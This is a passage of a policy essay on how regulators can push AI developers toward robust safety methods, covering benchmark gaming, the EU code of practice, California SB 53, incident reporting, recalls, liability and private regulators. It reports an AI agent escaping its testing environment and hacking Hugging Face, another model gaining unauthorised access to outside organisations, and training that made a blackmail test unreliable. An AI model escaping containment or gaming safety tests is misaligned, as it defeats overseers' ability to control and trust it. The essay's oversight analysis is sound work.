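Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises compliance by 20% and participation by 15%. Both figures are close to the largest gains they found, and both come from calculations with invented developers. The researchers drew these developers' valuations from two standard probability distributions. The 20% is a rise in spending on safety, so the improvement in safety depends on how much the money buys. Participation rises because the premium makes entering more profitable, which a simple subsidy could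 also do. The researchers also ran 100,000 simulated contests to check that a developer does worse by departing from its equilibrium strategy, but nobody has tried the auction with real companies.

Two assumptions matter more than the exact percentages. The first is that a safer model always costs more. To support it, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers on increasingly balanced data, from 5% minority examples to 50%, and a measure of unfairness fell from 22.55 to 9.38. But in Anthropic's blackmail experiments, the training that generalized better used far less text. The second assumption is that the developer and the regulator test on the same kind of data, so a good score in the developer's tests means a good score in the regulator's. Bornstein and colleagues' model therefore leaves out methods like A, which score well in testing but work badly elsewhere. They leave cases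 where the two sets of data differ to future work.

### When a larger reward makes gaming worse

Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about strong rewards applies here, because a developer paid for every point still gains from test-specific training after reaching the pass mark.

Rewarding better test results can encourage firms to game the test, as happened with European cars. Before 2007, according to the Cato Institute, no European policy depended directly on cars' official fuel-consumption ratings. Afterwards, EU standards and national taxes rewarded better laboratory results. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, found that gaming then rose sharply. According to the Cato Institute's summary of the research, which has the same title, about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy was false.

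Results were much harder to fake in the permit market, because a power plant needed a permit for each ton it emitted in normal operation, while a carmaker could earn its reward in a laboratory. Enforcement may also matter. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017) found that the gap between test and road results grew comparatively little in the United States, where manufacturers faced penalties for misstating fuel economy. The gap grew most in the EU, which had no central authority to impose such penalties.

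Suppose test-specific training costs an AI developer $1 million for each point it adds to the score, and a general safety improvement costs $3 million per point. If the government pays $2 million per point on a familiar test, only the test-specific training is profitable. On a fresh and broader test, test-specific training might cost $10 million per point, while the general improvement still costs $3 million. Neither is then profitable at $2 million per point, but at $4 million the general improvement is. A larger reward therefore encourages general safety improvements on the broad test, but on the familiar test even a small reward encourages gaming.

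Existing AI benchmarks may not be good enough to base rewards on. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the training method that ranked first on a deception benchmark did no better in a separate audit than one ranked near the middle. A payment for each extra benchmark point would have rewarded the first method more without getting a better audit result. A regulator could use a benchmark to set the minimum and base the reward on a different test that developers haven't practised on.

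*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests a broader measure for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would estimate the expected harm from each model using representative scenarios, and would separate the harm that AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway. Rewarding developers for reducing expected harm would credit them for safeguards and careful release as well as test scores. But the estimates would still rely partly on benchmark results, which developers could try to game.

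A reward for safety would probably do more good if it went to the AI developer rather than to the businesses that use its model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market in which a large developer sells model access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The developer may invest too little in safety because the businesses keep part of the benefit. Competition generally pushes the businesses themselves to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit.

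Tsoy also finds that minimum safety levels raise investment, though strict ones could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. In Laufer and colleagues' model, by contrast, weak rules can backfire. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. For catastrophes, graded rewards are a poor substitute for a firm minimum, because a developer could decide that the reward wasn't worth the cost.

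## Requirements on methods and checks after release

A government can regulate how developers choose their safety methods instead of refining the test or adding a reward. It could also hold developers responsible for what their models do after release. Either approach could change the choice between two of the earlier hypothetical methods. Method A costs $1 million and produces a model that behaves safely in 60% of untested cases, while method B costs $3 million and produces one that does so in 85%. Both clear a pass mark of 90, so a developer trying to cut costs picks A.

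### Duties about method in the EU's code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out several duties about method for companies that sign the EU's voluntary code. According to one recital, managing risk properly will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

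A cheap method that passes the test therefore isn't enough if a clearly better one exists. If experts agreed that B was the state of the art, a developer using A would have to show that A rules out the risk, and couldn't. But the state of the art might instead be method C, which is slightly safer than B and costs $8 million. A strict reading would require C, although B is better for society once we count the cost. The code also calls for safeguards in proportion to the risk, which gives the developer some basis to argue for B.

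This wording covers new methods as they appear, so it shouldn't lock in current technology the way a rule naming one type of equipment can. But the regulator has to know what the best current methods are. The code defines the state of the art as going beyond "best practice", and best practice as whatever the providers of these models accept as best, so the companies largely set the baseline. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages in at least five companies' existing documents for most measures in a draft of the code. The code probably demands little new from the most careful companies, but it gives the AI Office a standard to hold the others to.

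Measure 5.1 comes closest to requiring robustness directly. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or retraining meant to remove them, and how robust they must be depends partly on how the developer releases the model. A company that lets people download its model would struggle to justify relying only on suppressing knowledge, which O'Brien and colleagues found could return after harmless retraining. But the code doesn't define "sufficiently". It lists data filtering, output filters and refusal training as example safeguards and leaves the choice to the developer.

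The code is more prescriptive about cybersecurity, where it lists measures such as multi-factor authentication. A company may use a different measure if it explains how that measure achieves the same objective. This reduces the risk of locking in old technology, but the AI Office has to judge whether the alternative is equivalent.

Measure 4.1 requires a *safety margin*, an allowance for error when a company compares its model with the limits the company has set. The margin has to allow for tests that don't draw out the model's full abilities, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people might get around, but the code doesn't specify how large it must be.

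Adding a margin to the pass mark favours robust methods only if the margin is larger for fragile ones. Suppose the pass mark is 90, a fragile method A scores 94 and a robust method B scores 93. A margin of three points for every method changes nothing, because both still pass. If the margin is five points for A and two for B, A fails because it needs 95, and B passes because it needs only 92. But under the code the developer chooses the margin, and a developer that wants to use A has a reason to describe it as robust.

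### Making developers explain their choice

A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer can meet a pass mark with a test score alone, but for a safety case it also has to explain why the model should behave well in situations the test left out.

The code similarly requires a company, before release, to give the AI Office a report with a "detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable, and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report. For example, a developer might argue that its filter makes a model safe as long as nobody publishes an attack that works on most biological questions. If someone published such an attack, the developer would have to make a new argument.

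Requiring convincing evidence that a safety method works can change a developer's choice, because a fragile method is more expensive to defend. Suppose method A costs $1 million and method B costs $3 million. Convincing evidence costs another $3 million for A, because its training closely resembled the test, but only $0.5 million for B. The totals are then $4 million for A and $3.5 million for B, so the developer picks B. If the regulator accepts a weak argument for either method, the extra cost disappears and the developer goes back to A.

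Outside review matters because people who have built a model tend to look for evidence that it is safe. When outsiders examined Google DeepMind's published case that its models were unable to scheme against their overseers, they raised new concerns that affected how much anyone could rely on that case.

The report must also describe each safeguard's limitations. The code's example is training on instances of bad behaviour in a way that makes later ones harder to detect. Anthropic had a similar problem when it trained Claude on scenarios resembling its blackmail test, because a low score on the test was no longer a reliable sign of safety.

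A rule could go further and require a developer to disclose the alternatives it considered. Measure 10.1 does part of this by requiring signatories to be able to give the AI Office "justifications for choices of a particular best practice" or more advanced method. It doesn't expressly require a list of rejected methods, their costs or how well they performed in other tests. Such a list would show directly whether a company had rejected B to save $2 million. But a company that expects to publish the list might avoid investigating B, so the disclosure duty would probably work better with a requirement to search for alternatives.

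Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish its own list of the points in a model's development where companies have to make judgements about safety. Companies would then explain what they decided at each point, which would make their choices easier to compare. Martino Lena gives GPT-6 Astra as one example. OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released the model and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. A regulator could ask other companies how they had handled the same problem.

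### Bans on training on the test

The code discourages training on test data in two places. Its glossary lists "preventing use of test data in training" as one way to show that an evaluation is sound. It mentions the technique of respecting *canary strings*, unusual pieces of text that test writers put in their files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training. The rule on outside evaluations after release is firmer, since signatories may not train on the evaluators' questions or the model's replies without express permission.

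These provisions wouldn't stop a developer from training on imitations of the test. Anthropic's test-specific training used new scenarios that Claude had written, so a ban covering only the test's own data might not have applied. A broader ban could prevent useful training, because a developer that finds a real weakness needs to train on related situations.

The regulator could instead require a developer to disclose how closely its training resembled the test, and give the score less weight when the resemblance is strong. Disclosure would take an honest developer little effort, but to check it the regulator would need access to the training data, staff who understand that data, and probably another AI model to search for similarities.

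### What California requires

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains the main duties under SB 53, regulates methods much more lightly. Each large developer's published safety framework must describe how the company approaches "applying mitigations", incorporating "industry-consensus best practices" and using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law doesn't specify which safeguards to use, how well they must work or how much outside assessment is enough.

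A California developer could therefore choose A and describe it accurately, but it may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It would risk breaking this rule if it advertised A as robust when its own tests showed otherwise. Before releasing a model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Customers and courts could use this information, but the developer may remove details to protect trade secrets or security.

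These duties require little work from regulators and don't lock in current technology, but they also do little to make a developer choose B. In the bill text archived by AGORA, the legislature acknowledged that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

### What the EU's AI Office can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to back its demands for documents, access to models and corrective measures with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, roughly $67 billion a year, 3% would be about $2 billion. Independent evaluations can include access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

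The Office enforces the Act's duties, and signing the code is one way for a company to show that it meets them.

The Office started using its powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers and covered safety as well as copyright.

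The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned behaviour that an ordinary safety score would not have shown. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, describes an OpenAI agent that escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, so it asked about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

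Whether the Office can judge the answers depends largely on its staff. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit, faster hiring and better pay, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whistleblowers could be especially useful because an employee may know that the company rejected a safer method even if its official documents don't mention it.

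### The case for management-based rules

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum argue that management-based rules should be the main way to regulate AI. AI systems differ too much and change too quickly for a regulator to specify the right design or test in advance. Developers know more about their own systems, so they are better placed to find the risks and decide how to handle them.

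Coglianese and Crum illustrate this with a self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't tell whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. They suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night and prevented the accident. A fixed test would have helped only if its designers had thought of that situation.

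They still think other rules suit some risks. A regulator could reasonably hold an AI braking system to the same performance test as any other brake, and could require chatbots to give a crisis line number when a user asks about self-harm. Management-based rules would cover the many risks that are harder to specify.

The evidence from other industries is fairly encouraging. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less toxic air pollution in US states requiring companies to plan how to prevent it, and less foodborne illness after food safety planning became compulsory. Regulators can count emissions and illnesses, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a plan had reduced the chance of a rare AI disaster.

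The main objection to requiring written plans is that companies can game these too. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may "go through the motions", writing the plans without changing what they do, and they call for audits by regulators or third parties. Regulators could monitor a company with a bad record more often or require approval of its plan.

A sham plan is also becoming easier to produce. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI agents will be able to file transparency reports, correspond with regulators and turn legal requirements into internal procedures. This would save honest companies a lot of money, but a long, polished document would no longer show that anyone had worked hard on safety. An auditor would learn more by picking a few decisions at random and asking for the experiments behind them.

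### Incident reports and checks on real use

A developer that expects regulators to see its model's failures has more to lose by choosing A. Under the EU code, a company must report serious incidents to the AI Office within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved:

| Harm the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
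| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must later explain the causes, including any safeguards that failed. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

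Reporting costs little by itself, so it changes a developer's choice mainly when a report can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a recall. The reporting requirement also gives a careless developer a reason not to look for failures, because the deadline starts only when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident. To reduce this problem, the code requires companies to follow press reports and incident databases and to give users a way to report harm.

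Sampling real use would give the regulator a more direct measure of robustness. If it drew 200 real conversations that don't resemble the test and required 80% of the model's replies to be safe, method A would score about 60% and almost certainly fail. Method B would score about 85% and pass about 98% of the time. A cost-cutting developer would then choose B, even though A is cheaper. On-road emissions testing similarly measures how cars perform in real driving.

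The code requires companies to monitor their models after release, but it doesn't require a score of this kind. It suggests methods including user feedback, rewards for finding faults, and logs that protect privacy. Companies must normally also give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies usually can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

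Sampling raises privacy problems and needs people who can judge unfamiliar conversations. It would also rarely catch a catastrophic failure before the harm occurred, and it doesn't work well for downloadable models, because the developer can't see how people use them.

### Recalls

On 11 September 2026, a European Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The code also requires a company to restrict, withdraw or recall its own model if that is necessary to keep the risks acceptable.

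The threat of a recall can lead a developer to choose a robust method even if no victim ever sues. Suppose a recall costs the developer $10 million, and the chance of an incident serious enough to justify one is 30% with A and 5% with B. If the developer expects the regulator to order a recall after every such incident, the average total cost is $4 million for A and $3.5 million for B, so it prefers B. If it expects a recall only half the time, the average is $2.5 million for A and $3.25 million for B, so it prefers A.

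A regulator may well hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses depend on. Restricting one dangerous feature, or requiring a new safeguard by a certain date, would be less disruptive, so the threat would be more believable. No government can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### Liability and insurance

Courts can make a developer pay for harm without choosing a method or test in advance, so liability doesn't lock developers into existing technology. In the earlier example, however, the developer bore only 0.35 of the harm, less than the 0.4 needed for it to switch to B.

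Rules about records could raise that share above the threshold. If safety cases and incident reports helped victims prove 65% of cases instead of half, the share would rise to about 0.46 and the developer would choose B. This assumes victims can obtain the documents. The EU code treats much of what companies send to the AI Office as confidential, so a court might have to order its release.

Insurance helps when a disaster would cost more than the developer could pay. However, it can weaken the incentive to choose B unless the insurer can tell the methods apart. Suppose the developer is liable for half of the harm, which comes to $4 million for A and $1.5 million for B, and the insurer adds 20% for its own costs:

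| | Cost of A, including insurance | Cost of B, including insurance | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer charges according to the method | $5.8 million | $4.8 million | B |
| Insurer charges everyone the average price | $4.3 million | $6.3 million | A |

An insurer that has to pay for the harm a model causes has good reason to inspect it for weaknesses, just as American car insurers fund crash tests. But the insurer needs past claims or a credible estimate of the risk to set a premium, and there are no past claims for catastrophes that have never happened. Compulsory insurance could also keep a small developer out of the market if insurers charge it a high premium only because they know little about it.

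### Private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes dividing regulation between governments and licensed private regulators. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find better ways of checking and improving safety. One regulator might, for example, build an AI tool that continually samples a bank's transactions. The government would audit the private regulators and could refuse or withdraw their licences.

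Hadfield and Clark see this as a way to address two problems. Governments often lack the technical knowledge to write detailed AI rules, but if they leave the rules to industry, private companies end up making decisions that elected governments should make. (Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.)

This arrangement still has a pass mark, because the private regulator has to satisfy the government's measure of success. It could do so by teaching its clients to pass the same narrow test. It may also be lenient with a company that can switch to another regulator. The result therefore depends on how the government pays and supervises the private regulators.

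Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model this problem. A private regulator can be careful, which costs it 1 and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, or careless, which costs nothing and catches nobody. In the most interesting case, AI companies can see which kind of regulator they have and behave safely only if it is careful. With government payments of 1.2, the regulator's profit is:

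| How the government pays | Careful regulator | Careless regulator | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount to every regulator | 0.2 | 1.2 | Careless |
| A bounty for catching unsafe companies | −1 | 0 | Careless |
| A payment it withdraws if the regulator misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 | Careful |

A bounty for catching unsafe companies fails because companies behave safely when a careful regulator is watching, so the regulator catches no one and collects nothing. Making the bounty larger doesn't help. A payment that the government can withdraw rewards the careful regulator for deterring unsafe behaviour. In simulations where companies and regulators copied their more successful peers, these payments led many regulators, but not all, to become careful.

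The calculation assumes that the government always finds out when a careless regulator misses something. If it finds out only half the time, the careless regulator expects to keep 0.6, more than the careful one's 0.2. With a payment of 1.2, the government has to discover more than five in six misses. With a payment of 3, it has to discover only a little more than one in three, but Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments can also lead to too much regulation where the risks are low. Private regulators therefore reduce the government's need to design safety methods, but it still needs skilled investigators of its own.

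### Small companies and the cost of compliance

Almost all of these rules cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. If safety cases and audits cost $2 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a company earning $10 million, but about 0.003% for Anthropic. Quality paperwork can also be expensive. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites estimates from nuclear power, where quality control and assurance make up 41% of what steel costs and 23% of what concrete costs.

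The EU and California mostly deal with this by limiting their heaviest duties to the most capable models or the largest developers. The EU code also lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. These exemptions make sense while the most dangerous models are expensive to train, but they will work less well if small companies can build similar models cheaply.

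*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that a rule take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work at a low cost. This could spare small companies from hiring large legal teams, but it would delay protection until the technology was ready. Some of the most valuable checks, such as attacks by human experts, might also never become cheap.
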